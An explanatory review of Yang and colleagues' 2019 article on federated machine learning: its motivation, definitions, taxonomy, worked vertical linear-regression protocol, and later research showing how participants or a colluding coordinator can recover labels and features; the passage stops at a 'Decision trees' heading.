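# "Federated Machine Learning: Concept and Applications" (2019) by Qiang Yang and co-authors

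## What did the paper propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several owners, without any owner giving its raw data to the others. Each owner does part of the computation on its own machines and sends out only intermediate results, such as proposed changes to the model. Google researchers introduced the term in 2016 for training on mobile phones. In *Federated Machine Learning* (2019), Qiang Yang, Yang Liu, Tianjian Chen and Yongxin Tong extended the idea to organisations such as banks, hospitals and online shops.

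"Federated Machine Learning: Concept and Applications" is a 19-page article published online in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* on 28 January 2019. It is partly a survey of earlier work and partly a proposal. The authors define a framework, write out a training protocol for one simple kind of model and describe uses they hope for. They report no experiments, datasets, accuracy measurements or timings of their own. They rely on argument or other people's results to support their claims that the method loses no accuracy or leaks no data.

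The byline places Yang at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), Tong at Beihang University in Beijing, and Liu and Chen at WeBank, an online bank in Shenzhen. This understates WeBank's part, because Yang was also the bank's chief AI officer. He held that post from 2018 to 2025, according to *Professor YANG Qiang*, a profile from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), where he now works. He was also the journal's founding editor-in-chief, though that isn't evidence of an easy review. In March 2019, the China Computer Federation (CCF, 2019) listed Chen as a vice president in WeBank's AI department and Liu as a senior research fellow there.

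WeBank had good reason to want such a technology. The internet company Tencent initiated the bank, which opened in December 2014 and by 2018 had more than 100 million retail customers for online products such as micro-loans, according to PR Newswire's *HKUST and WeBank Launch First HK-Guangdong Joint Laboratory in Banking*. A lender that meets its borrowers only online can presumably learn a lot about them from other companies' data. When WeBank appointed Yang chief AI officer, it also made him chair of a joint laboratory whose agenda included federated transfer learning, according to China Banking News' *WeBank Appoints Yang Qiang as Chief AI Officer*. WeBank has since marketed "federated advertising" and "federated recommendation" on its own AI page. At least three of the four authors worked for a company with a commercial stake in the paper's technical claims, and parts of the article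 read like a pitch, though this doesn't make the claims wrong.

### Islands of data, and laws against joining them

Yang and colleagues start from the problem of data shortage. AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players in 2016, had 300,000 games to learn from, but most industries have far less data, or data of poor quality. According to Yang's slide deck *GDPR, Data Shortage and AI*, law firms that review contracts typically have 10,000 to 20,000 labelled samples, and a lender may have only about 100 examples of large loans.

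Another organization often holds the missing data. An online seller that wants to recommend products knows its goods and what each customer has bought, but not how much the customer can afford or how they usually pay, which a bank knows. The customer's tastes might be easiest to learn from a social network. Yang and colleagues call such separate holdings "isolated islands" and blame competition, privacy and security worries, and complicated administrative procedures. They write that even departments of the same company resist combining their data.

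Their other examples come from finance and medicine. Some people borrow from one bank to repay another, which neither bank can detect alone, but the banks don't want to show each other their customer lists. Each hospital holds a limited number of sensitive records, many without the labels, such as a confirmed diagnosis, that a model needs to learn. The authors expect that a model trained on all the hospitals' records together would do much better than current ones. This is plausible, but they don't measure the improvement.

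The second problem is legal. Yang and colleagues point to public anger over Facebook's handling of user data in the Cambridge Analytica affair and to the wave of legislation around that time. Their main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. In their summary, the GDPR requires businesses to write user agreements in clear, plain language, lets people have their personal data deleted (the "right to be forgotten") and allows stiff fines for violations. They also cite two Chinese laws, which they call the Cyber Security Law and the General Principles of the Civil Law and date to 2017. They say these laws forbid internet businesses to leak or tamper with the personal information they collect, and require contracts for trading data with third parties to respect data protection duties.

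The paper's references to Chinese law need small corrections. The Cybersecurity Law passed in November 2016 and took effect on 1 June 2017. Article 42, as translated in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, is also more specific than the paper's summary. It bars network operators from giving personal information to others without the person's consent, unless the information has been processed so that no one can be identified and the anonymity cannot be undone. The General Principles of the Civil Law date from 1986 and contained no explicit right to privacy, as Conventus Law (2017) explains. The paper evidently refers to the National People's Congress' *General Provisions of the Civil Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which took effect on 1 October of that year.

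Yang and colleagues conclude that the data transactions ordinarily used to build commercial AI violate laws such as the GDPR. One company collects data and transfers it to a second, which cleans and merges it. A third company builds models from the merged data and sells them as a service. The people whose data is transferred may have no clear idea what the models will do. Industry needs to combine its data, but the law often forbids it. Yang and colleagues present federated learning as "a possible solution", and say they want the field to put less effort into raising model performance and more into lawful ways of combining data.

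### From Google's phones to any organisation

The scheme they built on had a narrower purpose, which was to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without copying that data to a data centre. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to a random fraction of the phones, and each phone trains it further on its own data and sends back the result. The server then averages the returned models, weighting each by its number of training examples. The new shared model is $\sum_k (n_k/n)\,w^k$, where $w^k$ is the model from phone $k$, $n_k$ is its number of examples and $n$ is the total. Phones have slow connections and can usually take part only while charging on free wi-fi, so the researchers had each phone do more work per round,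 which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They acknowledged in the 2016 paper that users must still place some trust in the server. By April 2017 Google was testing the method on search suggestions in Gboard, its Android keyboard, as McMahan and Ramage (2017) reported in *Federated Learning*.

All the phones in this scheme hold the same kind of data, because every keyboard records typing. Companies rarely hold such similar data. A bank and a shop in the same city may serve the same people but record entirely different things about them. Neither company then has all the inputs, so they can't train two complete models and average them. Yang and colleagues therefore redefine federated learning more broadly, as "a general concept for all privacy-preserving decentralized collaborative machine learning techniques", and divide it into horizontal, vertical and transfer forms according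 to what the data owners have in common.

That very wide definition covers work much older than the name, such as the methods that Jaideep Vaidya and Chris Clifton published from 2002 onwards for finding patterns in data that different organisations hold about the same people. Yang and colleagues discuss this earlier work at some length. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI*, a later opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, credits WeBank's researchers with extending federated learning to dealings between businesses. That is a bit generous, because the 2019 article itself cites a 2017 paper by Stephen Hardy and colleagues, with "private federated learning on vertically partitioned data" in its title, that already covers training across two organisations with different information about the same people. Yang and colleagues mostly added a common name, a way of sorting the techniques,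 and a business case.

### The formal definition

Suppose there are $N$ data owners, $F_1, \dots, F_N$, with datasets $D_1, \dots, D_N$. The conventional approach is to pool everything into $D = D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_N$ and train a model, $M_{SUM}$, on the pool. In a federated system the owners train a model $M_{FED}$ together, and no owner $F_i$ exposes its data $D_i$ to the others. Let $V_{SUM}$ and $V_{FED}$ be the accuracies of the two models, and let $\delta$ be a non-negative number. If

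$$|V_{FED} - V_{SUM}| < \delta,$$

then Yang and colleagues say that the federated algorithm has "$\delta$-accuracy loss".

For example, if the pooled model has an accuracy of 0.90 and the federated model 0.88, the gap is 0.02. The algorithm then has $\delta$-accuracy loss for any $\delta$ above 0.02, but not for 0.02, because the inequality is strict.

Yang and co-authors write that the two accuracies should be "very close", but their formula sets no upper limit on $\delta$, so every federated model satisfies it for some value. The formula measures the gap but doesn't provide a test that a system could fail. Comparing against the pooled model is also a little awkward because, by their own account, the owners often cannot lawfully build it, and then they cannot measure $\delta$ on their real data. A bank deciding whether to join would probably care more about how the federated model compares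 with the one it can train by itself. If the bank's own model already has an accuracy of 0.87, joining the federation in the example gains it one percentage point, and $\delta$ does not measure that gain.

The privacy half of the definition includes no numerical measure. According to a footnote, data security can mean different things in different scenarios, but it must provide a meaningful guarantee.

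### Protecting what the owners exchange

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping raw data local is not enough for privacy, since the intermediate results depend on that data and can reveal some of it. They note that early federated systems exposed their updates with no security guarantee, and they review several techniques for protecting them.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each learns nothing beyond its own input and the output. Say three firms want to know their combined losses but will not reveal their individual figures. A firm with losses of 5 can split the number into random-looking pieces that add up to it, such as 12, −10 and 3, then keep one piece and give one to each of the other firms. The others do the same. Each firm then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the subtotal, and the three subtotals add up to the combined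 losses. No firm sees enough pieces to work out another's figure. Training a model takes far more elaborate calculations than one sum, and Yang and colleagues warn that full secrecy usually requires complicated protocols that may run inefficiently. Some designs reveal a little information so that they can run faster.

With additively homomorphic encryption, a computer can do limited arithmetic on numbers that it cannot read:

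$$\mathrm{Enc}(3) \oplus \mathrm{Enc}(5) \;\rightarrow\; \text{decrypts to } 8.$$

Here $\oplus$ stands for the operation on encrypted numbers that corresponds to addition. A computer can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one, so an encrypted 3 times an unencrypted 4 decrypts to 12. Anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The paper's worked protocol uses this technique, with two companies exchanging encrypted results and a third party holding the private key. It suits simple models, which need little more than sums and products. Many other models use curved functions, which the designer has to replace with polynomial approximations, losing some accuracy.

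Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change a published result, usually by adding random noise. A hospital with 100 diabetic patients might publish 103, so a reader who knew about 99 of them could not be confident whether a neighbour was the hundredth. More noise gives more privacy but a less accurate result. Yang and colleagues object that differential privacy and k-anonymity, an older method that blurs records until each looks the same as several others, still require sending the data to someone else. That is true of only some uses. They cite a 2017 paper by Robin Geyer, Tassilo Klein and Moin Nabi in which noise hides each participant's contribution during federated training, and Google later combined federated learning with differential privacy on phones, as McMahan and Thakurta (2022) describe in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy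 Guarantees*.

### An alliance of enterprises

Even with good cryptography, a company needs a reason to let a competitor benefit from its data. To provide one, Yang and colleagues propose what they call a data alliance, and they describe federated learning as a business model as well as a technology. Cloud computing customers send their data to a remote processor and download the results, whereas alliance members would keep their data, share a model, and divide the profits from it.

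The division would depend on each member's contribution. Once the model is in use, the members permanently record how well it performs on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of and no single party can secretly change. Members that provide more data benefit more, which is meant to attract others. The authors expect organisations to join however much data they hold, and they propose to draw up standards for federated learning in various fields so that companies can start using it soon.

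The incentive scheme is the least developed part of the article. The article gives no formula for a member's contribution, and the amount of data is a poor substitute because 100,000 records that repeat what another member already has may add nothing to the model, while a few thousand records of rare cases may improve it a lot. A blockchain can preserve whatever figure the members agree on, but it can't establish that the figure is fair, which is unusually hard to check when no member may look at another's data. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI*, a later piece in *Communications of the ACM*, still lists incentives for organisations among the problems that need further study.

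## How does the paper divide federated learning, and how does each kind train a model?

Each owner's data forms a table with one row per person and one column per feature, such as age or income. Some tables also have a column of labels, the outcomes the model should learn to predict, such as whether a customer repaid a loan. Yang and colleagues write $X$ for the features, $Y$ for the labels and $I$ for the sample IDs, which identify the people. They sort federated learning by which of these any two owners, $i$ and $j$, have in common.

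| Kind | Features | Labels | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | $X_i = X_j$ | $Y_i = Y_j$ | $I_i \neq I_j$ | Two regional banks |
| Vertical | $X_i \neq X_j$ | $Y_i \neq Y_j$ | $I_i = I_j$ | A bank and an online shop in one city |
| Transfer | $X_i \neq X_j$ | $Y_i \neq Y_j$ | $I_i \neq I_j$ | A bank in China and an online shop in the United States |

Two regional banks do the same business, so they record the same things about different customers. Their tables could be stacked, with a horizontal line between them. A bank and an online shop in the same city record different things about mostly the same people, so their tables could be placed side by side, with a vertical line between them. A Chinese bank and an American online shop have few customers and few features in common, so their tables barely fit together either way.

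### Horizontal training

Horizontal training is the simpler case, because every participant has all the columns and can run the whole model on its own rows. In each round, the participants use their own data to compute gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error. They disguise the gradients with encryption, noise or secret sharing and send them to a server. The server adds them up and sends back the total, while the disguise hides each participant's contribution from it. Each participant then updates its own copy of the model, and the rounds continue until the error stops falling.

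The server adds up the gradients much as the three firms secretly summed their losses. In one version, the participants agree beforehand on random numbers that add up to zero, and each adds one of them to its gradient, so the numbers cancel in the server's total.

In Google's scheme, phones send back whole models instead of gradients, but the two schemes are otherwise similar. The architecture doesn't depend on the type of model, and every participant ends up with all the model's parameters. A bank can therefore score a new customer without help from the other participants.

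### Vertical training

A bank and a shop can't compute their gradients alone, because the model's error depends on both companies' columns. In the paper's protocol, company A has only features, company B has features and the labels, and a coordinator, C, holds the decryption key. Yang and colleagues assume that C is honest and doesn't collude with either company. They suggest that a government body or a protected area of a computer processor could serve as C. A and B are "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

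The companies must first find the customers they have in common, a step called entity alignment. Yang and colleagues cite existing methods for this. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017) describe one in detail in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution*, as part of an earlier system that also had parties A, B and C. Each company turns its customers' names, birth dates and other details into codes that tolerate typing errors, and C pairs up the most similar codes. C then tells each company how to reorder its rows and sends encrypted marks showing which rows have a match, so neither company learns which customers they share. The alignment described in the 2019 article gives less privacy, since it hides only the customers the companies do not share.

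Training then repeats these steps:

1. C creates a pair of keys and gives A and B the public one. (C needs to do this only once.)
2. A and B encrypt their intermediate results and exchange them.
3. Each company computes its own encrypted gradient, adds a random mask and sends the result to C. B also sends the encrypted loss, which measures the model's total error.
4. C decrypts these values and returns them. A and B subtract their masks and update their own parameters.

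Yang and colleagues work this out for linear regression, in which each feature counts towards the prediction in proportion to its size. With one feature per company, customer $i$'s prediction is $u_i^A + u_i^B$, where $u_i^A = \Theta_A x_i^A$ is A's parameter times A's feature, and $u_i^B = \Theta_B x_i^B$ is the same for B. The residual is the prediction minus the true label, $d_i = u_i^A + u_i^B - y_i$. Without regularisation, an optional penalty on large parameters, the loss is the sum of the squared residuals:

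$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (u_i^A)^2 + \sum_i (u_i^B - y_i)^2 + 2\sum_i u_i^A\,(u_i^B - y_i).$$

A can calculate the first sum alone, and B can calculate the second. The third combines both companies' data, but B can calculate it by multiplying A's encrypted numbers by numbers that B can read, which additively homomorphic encryption allows. The encryption also works for the paper's gradients, $\sum_i d_i x_i^A$ for A and $\sum_i d_i x_i^B$ for B, because they have the same form.

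### One round with three customers

Say A and B share three customers and both parameters start at 1.

| Customer | A's feature | B's feature | Label | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A encrypts its contributions to the predictions (1, 2 and 3) and the sum of their squares (14), and sends them to B. B subtracts the labels from its own contributions and gets −3 each time, with squares that add up to 27. For the mixed term, B multiplies A's encrypted contributions by −3, adds the results and doubles the sum to get an encrypted −36. The encrypted loss is therefore 14 + 27 − 36 = 5, which B sends to C. B also adds −3 to each of A's encrypted contributions to get the encrypted residuals −2, −1 and 0, which it can't read either, and sends them to A.

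A multiplies each encrypted residual by its own feature value and adds the products to get an encrypted gradient of (−2 × 1) + (−1 × 2) + (0 × 3) = −4. B does the same with its features and gets −5. A then adds a mask of 10 and B adds a mask of 7, so when C decrypts the gradients it sees only 6 and 2. C returns these values, and the companies subtract their masks to recover −4 and −5.

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move in each round. At a rate of 0.05, A's parameter becomes 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2 and B's becomes 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25. The predictions are now 3.7, 3.65 and 3.6, and the loss falls from 5 to 2.1725. With more rounds, the parameters would approach 1 and 2, which fit all three labels exactly.

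The paper's gradient formula mistakenly omits the factor of 2 that comes from differentiating the squared error, so the true gradients are −8 and −10. Here the learning rate can make up for the difference, since the true gradients at a rate of 0.025 lead to the same step. The mistake matters a little more with regularisation, because the formula keeps the penalty's gradient at full size and so gives the penalty twice its intended weight. Halving the penalty corrects this.

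After training, A and B each know only their own parameter, so neither can make full predictions if the other leaves the alliance. To make a prediction, C sends both companies a customer's ID, each returns its contribution, and C adds the two. With the parameters from the round above, A would return 2.4 and B 2.5 for a customer with a value of 2 for both features, giving a prediction of 4.9.

### What "lossless" means

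Yang and colleagues call this model "lossless" because the companies receive exactly the loss and gradients that they would get if all the data were in one place. The encryption adds no noise and the masks cancel, so apart from rounding, the federated model is as accurate as the pooled one. This is correct for linear regression, but the pooled model in this comparison is trained only on the same aligned customers. If only 60,000 of a bank's 100,000 customers also use the shop, the protocol ignores the other 40,000.

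Alignment errors could also make the model less accurate. Hardy and colleagues proved that linking the wrong people harms the model more when their labels differ. They tested their system on about 160,000 loan records, after adding realistic names and other identifiers with typing errors. It mismatched about 1% of the people, but its accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of ordinary logistic regression on perfectly linked data.

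Logistic regression, the usual simple model for yes-or-no outcomes such as loan defaults, isn't exactly lossless under this kind of encryption. Its loss for one customer is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is large and positive when the model is confidently right. This is one of the curved functions that need a polynomial stand-in, and Hardy and colleagues used a second-order Taylor approximation:

$$\log(1+e^{-z}) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}z + \tfrac{1}{8}z^2.$$

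The approximation is good near $z = 0$. At $z = 1$ the true loss is 0.313 and the polynomial gives 0.318. At $z = 4$ the true loss is 0.018, but the polynomial gives 0.693, the same as for a model that gives both classes equal probability. The polynomial is lowest at $z = 2$ and penalises any greater confidence, so training settles on different parameters. Using a higher-order polynomial doesn't easily fix this. The third-order version is identical to the second, the fourth- and fifth-order versions can go negative and are unsuitable for minimising, and the sixth takes a lot of computation under encryption.

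The different parameters usually predict about as well. On nine datasets, Hardy and colleagues found that the approximation changed accuracy, and a related score for how well a model ranks cases, by at most 1.8 percentage points, and sometimes improved them. But they estimated that encryption slowed training about a hundredfold.

### Transfer learning

The 2019 article only sketches federated transfer learning. In its example, companies A and B share very few customers, and the goal is to predict labels for everyone in A's data. Yang and colleagues propose using the shared customers to learn a common representation, which turns either company's features into comparable numbers, and then applying it to everyone else. They write that the overall architecture stays the same and only the exchanged results change, but give no formulas for those results.

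Three of the four authors worked out the details in a companion paper, originally titled "Secure Federated Transfer Learning". Liu, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *A Secure Federated Transfer Learning Framework*, swap the roles, so that A has the labels and B needs the predictions. Each company trains a neural network that turns its own features into a list of numbers, $u$. The training has two main goals. When both companies know a person, their two lists should be similar, and when A has the label for one of B's customers, the prediction should be right. The prediction for B's customer $j$ is

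$$\varphi(u_j^B) = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A} y_i^A \,\big(u_i^A \cdot u_j^B\big),$$

where $N_A$ is the number of people in A's data and each label $y_i^A$ is +1 or −1. The product $u_i^A \cdot u_j^B$ is large when the two lists resemble each other, so a customer scores above zero if they look more like A's positive cases than its negative ones.

Liu and colleagues use the same polynomial approximation as Hardy's group and offer two ways to protect the calculation. One uses homomorphic encryption without a coordinator, and each company decrypts the other's masked gradients. The other splits every number into two random-looking pieces, one for each company, and needs a third party only to prepare random numbers in advance.

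They tested both on photos from the website Flickr. A had 1,000 text tags and the labels, and B had 634 measurements of the images, such as colours. The task was to tell, for instance, whether a photo showed a person. With 100 labelled examples, the encrypted version and transfer learning without the approximation both had an F1 score of 0.697, on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. The version with split numbers scored 0.703. So protecting the data barely affected accuracy.

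The benefit of federation was less clear. In the same test, plain logistic regression without federation scored 0.694, a difference well within the variation between runs. The gap was larger for recognising sky with 200 examples, at 0.718 against 0.696. Liu and colleagues write that their models did significantly better under all conditions, which overstates these results. Half of the photos in these comparisons were also common to both parties, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work for a bank in China and a shop in the United States. Performance improved as the overlap grew, which suggests that the case transfer learning was meant to solve, where there is very little overlap, is also the hardest.

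### Dividing by system instead of by data

Later in 2019, Avent, Kairouz and a large group of colleagues, including Yang, proposed a narrower definition of federated learning in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. It requires a central server or service provider to coordinate the training. The clients keep their raw data and send only "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation", which contain as little information as the task allows. The new definition excludes peer-to-peer learning, which Yang's earlier definition covers, and sets no condition on accuracy. Vertical training does not fit the definition well, because the companies exchange intermediate results for each customer and sometimes train without a server, but the later paper still discusses it as federated learning.

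Avent and colleagues also emphasise a different division, between cross-device and cross-silo learning. Cross-device learning involves up to 10 billion phones or other devices. Only a fraction of them are available at any time, and at least 5% of those in a round may drop out. Cross-silo learning typically involves 2 to 100 organisations that are almost always online. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that system constraints mainly define these two settings and that many others are possible.

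An engineer needs to know whether participants will drop out in the middle of a round, but can't tell this from the labels "horizontal" and "vertical", or tell from "cross-silo" whether each participant can run the whole model. Cross-device learning is always horizontal in the survey's scheme, while cross-silo learning can be horizontal or vertical. The paper's division is therefore most useful for organisations, which were its intended audience.

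### How well the three kinds fit real data

Read literally, the formulas don't fit the paper's own examples. A bank and a shop in one city share most but not all of their customers, so $I_i \neq I_j$, and the pair counts as transfer learning. Yang and colleagues even explain that the vertical protocol needs entity alignment because the two groups of users differ. Saha and Ahmad (2020), in *Federated Transfer Learning*, restate the conditions as matters of degree. Horizontal learning needs a large overlap in features, vertical learning needs a large overlap in people, and transfer learning is for small overlaps in both. This is surely what Yang and colleagues meant, although the restatement sets no threshold for a large overlap.

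The formulas also cover only three of the eight possible combinations, since features, labels and people can each match or differ. For example, none of the three kinds would include two hospitals that take the same measurements from different patients, one to predict diabetes and the other to predict heart disease.

Data can also be split both ways at once, which is a bigger problem. *HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of payments between banks. A payment network has the amount, time and currency of each transfer and a record of which ones were suspicious, while the banks have information about the account holders. The data is split horizontally among the banks, which keep similar records on different customers, and vertically between the banks and the network. Horizontal training would leave the network's information unused, and the vertical protocol in Yang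 et al. doesn't cover payments whose sender and receiver use different banks.

Khan and colleagues combine the two methods. The banks turn their account data into lists of numbers, which the network uses to make a prediction before sending back gradients. From time to time, the banks average their models. On simulated data with ten banks and about 810,000 transactions, the combined method scored 0.78 out of 1 on a measure of fraud detection, compared with 0.65 for the network alone and 0.84 for a model trained on pooled data. With two banks and a different simulator, the combined method scored 0.80, the network alone 0.53 and the pooled model 0.91. Sharing clearly improved the scores, but they remained well below those of the pooled models. The method also doesn't yet protect the lists of numbers that the banks send.

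Several recent surveys replace transfer learning with "hybrid" as the third kind. *Multimodal Federated Learning* (2025) defines hybrid learning as a split by both people and features, with horizontal and vertical as special cases, and *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) describes it as the most general and challenging setting. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) treats transfer learning as an example of hybrid learning, but *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) treats it as a special case of vertical learning. The confusion probably goes back to the paper, which lists two layouts of data alongside a method for coping with an awkward layout. The method also doesn't cover every case that fits its formula. If owners have some features in common but different people, as in *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces*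 (2025), Liu's method has no shared people to learn from.

Real records are also incomplete. In *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity*, Wu, Liang and Shi (2026) consider medical data in which sites have different patients and separate custodians keep different kinds of measurement. Some patients also lack a whole block of data, such as a heart recording. They treat missing blocks as a separate problem from who holds the data. Their method still assumes someone has already aligned the records.

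In *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that few pairs of databases had the fully matching records that $I_i = I_j$ requires for vertical training. They repeatedly sampled 1,000 databases from a collection of 100,000 built from Wikidata, and compared all the pairs that shared a column or were linked indirectly through other databases. Only 0.2% of these pairs had fully matching records, and another 3.5% matched in part. A further 70.9% had columns in common but no exact matches between records, and the remaining 25.4% had no common columns. The researchers also reviewed 23 vertical training algorithms. All of them could handle full matches, but only six could handle partial matches, two could handle inexact matches, and none could handle pairs without common columns.

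The 0.2% figure is a poor guide to business, though, because Wikidata contains public facts on many subjects and the researchers paired databases without considering whether their owners had reason to cooperate. A bank and a shop that both record phone numbers should be much easier to match. But their customer lists would rarely be identical, so partial overlap is probably normal in vertical training. Horizontal training avoids the matching problem, and it is by far the most common kind in bioinformatics, according to *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025).

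## Do the paper's security assumptions hold?

Yang and colleagues assume honest participants and an honest-but-curious server in horizontal federated learning. In vertical learning, they assume that companies A and B are honest-but-curious, that an attacker controls at most one of them, and that the third party, C, colludes with neither. They make the same assumptions for transfer learning. Under these conditions, each company in a vertical system should learn nothing about the other's data except what it can infer from its own input and the output.

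For horizontal learning, the authors rely on other researchers' proofs that a server can add up disguised gradients without seeing any of them. For vertical learning, they give their own few-sentence argument and conclude that it proves the protocol secure.

### Fewer equations than unknowns

In each round A receives its gradient, $\sum_i d_i x_i^A$. A knows its own features, so the gradient gives it one equation per feature, with one unknown residual $d_i$ per shared customer. With 20 features and 60,000 customers, A has 20 equations in 60,000 unknowns, and infinitely many solutions fit. Yang and colleagues assume that customers far outnumber features, and conclude that neither A nor B can learn any information from the other. That conclusion is a bit strong, because 20 equations still rule out most combinations of residuals, but they won't normally determine any one customer's residual.

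The paper's formulas add up all the shared customers in every round. Training software usually takes a small batch at a time because this is faster, and then the customers may no longer outnumber the features. Say a batch has two customers, whose features at A are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and A receives the gradient (−3, −1). Then

$$d_1 + d_2 = -3, \qquad d_2 = -1,$$

so the residuals are −2 and −1. A third customer with features (0, 1) would block this. The second equation becomes $d_2 + d_3 = -1$, and the residuals could be −2, −1 and 0, or −3, 0 and −1, or infinitely many other combinations.

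Even then A may learn a lot, because in the paper's written steps C also returns the loss, which is the sum of the squared residuals. If the loss is 5, only two combinations remain: −2, −1 and 0, or −4/3, −5/3 and 2/3. (The paper's table of the same protocol leaves out this transfer, and an engineer could too.)

Residuals can reveal the labels. If all the parameters start at zero, the first predictions are zero and each residual is minus the label. In the two-customer batch, A would learn that the labels are 2 and 1.

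### Recovering labels and features

In *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022) proved when this happens in logistic regression. If a batch has no more customers than a company has features, the company can almost certainly solve for every customer's coefficient, the counterpart of the residual. The proof assumes that feature values vary continuously, which yes-or-no features don't. (Hu, Tang and colleagues call the label holder A, while Yang and co-authors call it B.)

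With labels coded as +1 and −1 and the usual polynomial approximation, the coefficient is

$$f_i = \theta^\top x_i - 2y_i,$$

where $\theta^\top x_i$ is the model's combined score for customer $i$. The label term is always 2 or −2. While the score stays between −2 and 2, the sign of $f_i$ is therefore the opposite of the label, and A can read the label off. If the parameters start at zero and each customer's feature vector has length at most 1, the theorem guarantees this for about the first 277 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01. With batches of 100, that covers 27,700 customers, though A would need at least 100 features.

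B already has the labels, so it can subtract what it knows from the coefficient and find A's contribution to each prediction. If A has only one feature, contributions of 2 and 6 mean the second customer's value is three times the first's. Reshuffling the batches lets B link these ratios across the whole dataset, and the changes from round to round let it work out the scale. B then knows A's feature for every customer, except that it can't tell whether all the signs are reversed. With 1,000 batches per pass through the data, ten passes would very probably be enough.

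Hu and colleagues also proved that B cannot in general recover A's exact values by observation alone if A has two or more features and B doesn't know A's starting parameters. For example, a customer with features (3, 4) contributes 3 under parameters (1, 0), and so does one with features (4, 3) under parameters (0, 1). Rotating all of A's data and parameters together leaves every contribution unchanged, so infinitely many datasets fit what B sees. But rotation preserves the distances between customers, so B may still learn which of them resemble each other.

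The experiments cover less than the theorems. Hu and colleagues tested the sign rule on handwritten zeros and ones and on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, without first solving for the coefficients. They couldn't have found the coefficients for the credit data from the gradients alone, because each batch held 256 customers and the two companies had only 23 features between them. On the digits, the rule stayed 100% accurate for ten passes longer when the parameters started at zero than when they started at small random values. Random starting values also made the rule less than perfectly accurate on the credit data, but training converged more slowly with them.

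### Linear regression in WeBank's software

Li, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning*, attacked linear regression in FATE, WeBank's open-source software for federated learning. B again solves for A's contributions. Comparing successive rounds on the same batch then gives B equations about products of A's feature values. If B can also ask for predictions on inputs of its own choosing, the answers reveal A's parameters and give it a further set of equations. For $n$ features at A, this leaves

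$$\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2}$$

values that B must know already to recover the rest. That is none for one or two features and 36 for ten.

In a test on motor sensor data with two features at A, B recovered everything with an average error of about 0.04%. With seven features at A, B had to know 31% of the values beforehand. The regression tests used at most 76 records each. The two-feature result doesn't contradict Hu's theorem, because B here learns from its queries as well as from training. Yang's protocol would block those queries, since C sends out only customers' IDs. But C sees each company's contribution for a known customer.

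Larger batches give less protection than the equation count suggests. Li and colleagues let B add columns of random numbers to its data, and each column supplies another equation. They still call B honest-but-curious, although Yang and colleagues would presumably count this as faking an input. Yang and colleagues concede that a cheating company could learn some of the other's intermediate values, but argue that the distorted results would alarm its partner. In a test on breast cancer data, the random columns made almost no difference to the model's loss, so the partner would have had little to notice.

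Hu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a version of the protocol without C, where each company decrypts for the other. An encrypted number can hold far more data than a gradient needs, and a dishonest company can use the spare space to obtain at least 31 times as many equations. The random mask that protects its gradient also hides the cheating from the other company. A company with ten features could solve batches of 310 customers instead of ten.

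### If the coordinator takes sides

Everything above leaves C honest. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, considered what happens if C helps B. With C's private key, B can read A's contribution to every prediction. In the version of the protocol that they attacked, C also sees A's gradients without masks, and so knows how A's parameters change. For each customer,

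$$\text{change in A's contribution} = \text{change in A's parameters} \times \text{A's features},$$

and only the features are unknown. Suppose A's two parameters rise by 0.2 and 0.1 in one round and by 0.1 and 0.3 in the next, and a customer's contribution rises by 0.7 and then 1.1. The only features that fit are 2 and 3.

In FATE, this attack exposed all of A's training data in a credit dataset and a vehicle dataset when batches had fewer than 500 records. It failed on a breast cancer dataset because too many of the equations repeated the same information. Li and colleagues, who also assumed collusion but used slightly different equations, recovered all of A's data in every test. Five of the seven researchers in Weng's group worked at Ant Group, a rival of WeBank, but anyone can check the algebra.

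The attack violates the paper's assumption that C is neutral, so it doesn't refute the paper's argument. But companies may struggle to find a neutral C. According to Weng and colleagues, one of the participants usually runs the coordinator for convenience. Yang and colleagues suggest using Intel's SGX, a protected area of the processor, for C, but it isn't completely safe. Researchers have extracted secrets from it through side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing.

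In the 2019 paper, Yang and co-authors mention possible leakage to C, which they say "may or may not be considered to be privacy violation", and suggest masks as a further precaution. Masks would have hidden A's parameter changes from C, but they wouldn't have stopped B from using C's key to read A's contributions.

### Decision trees

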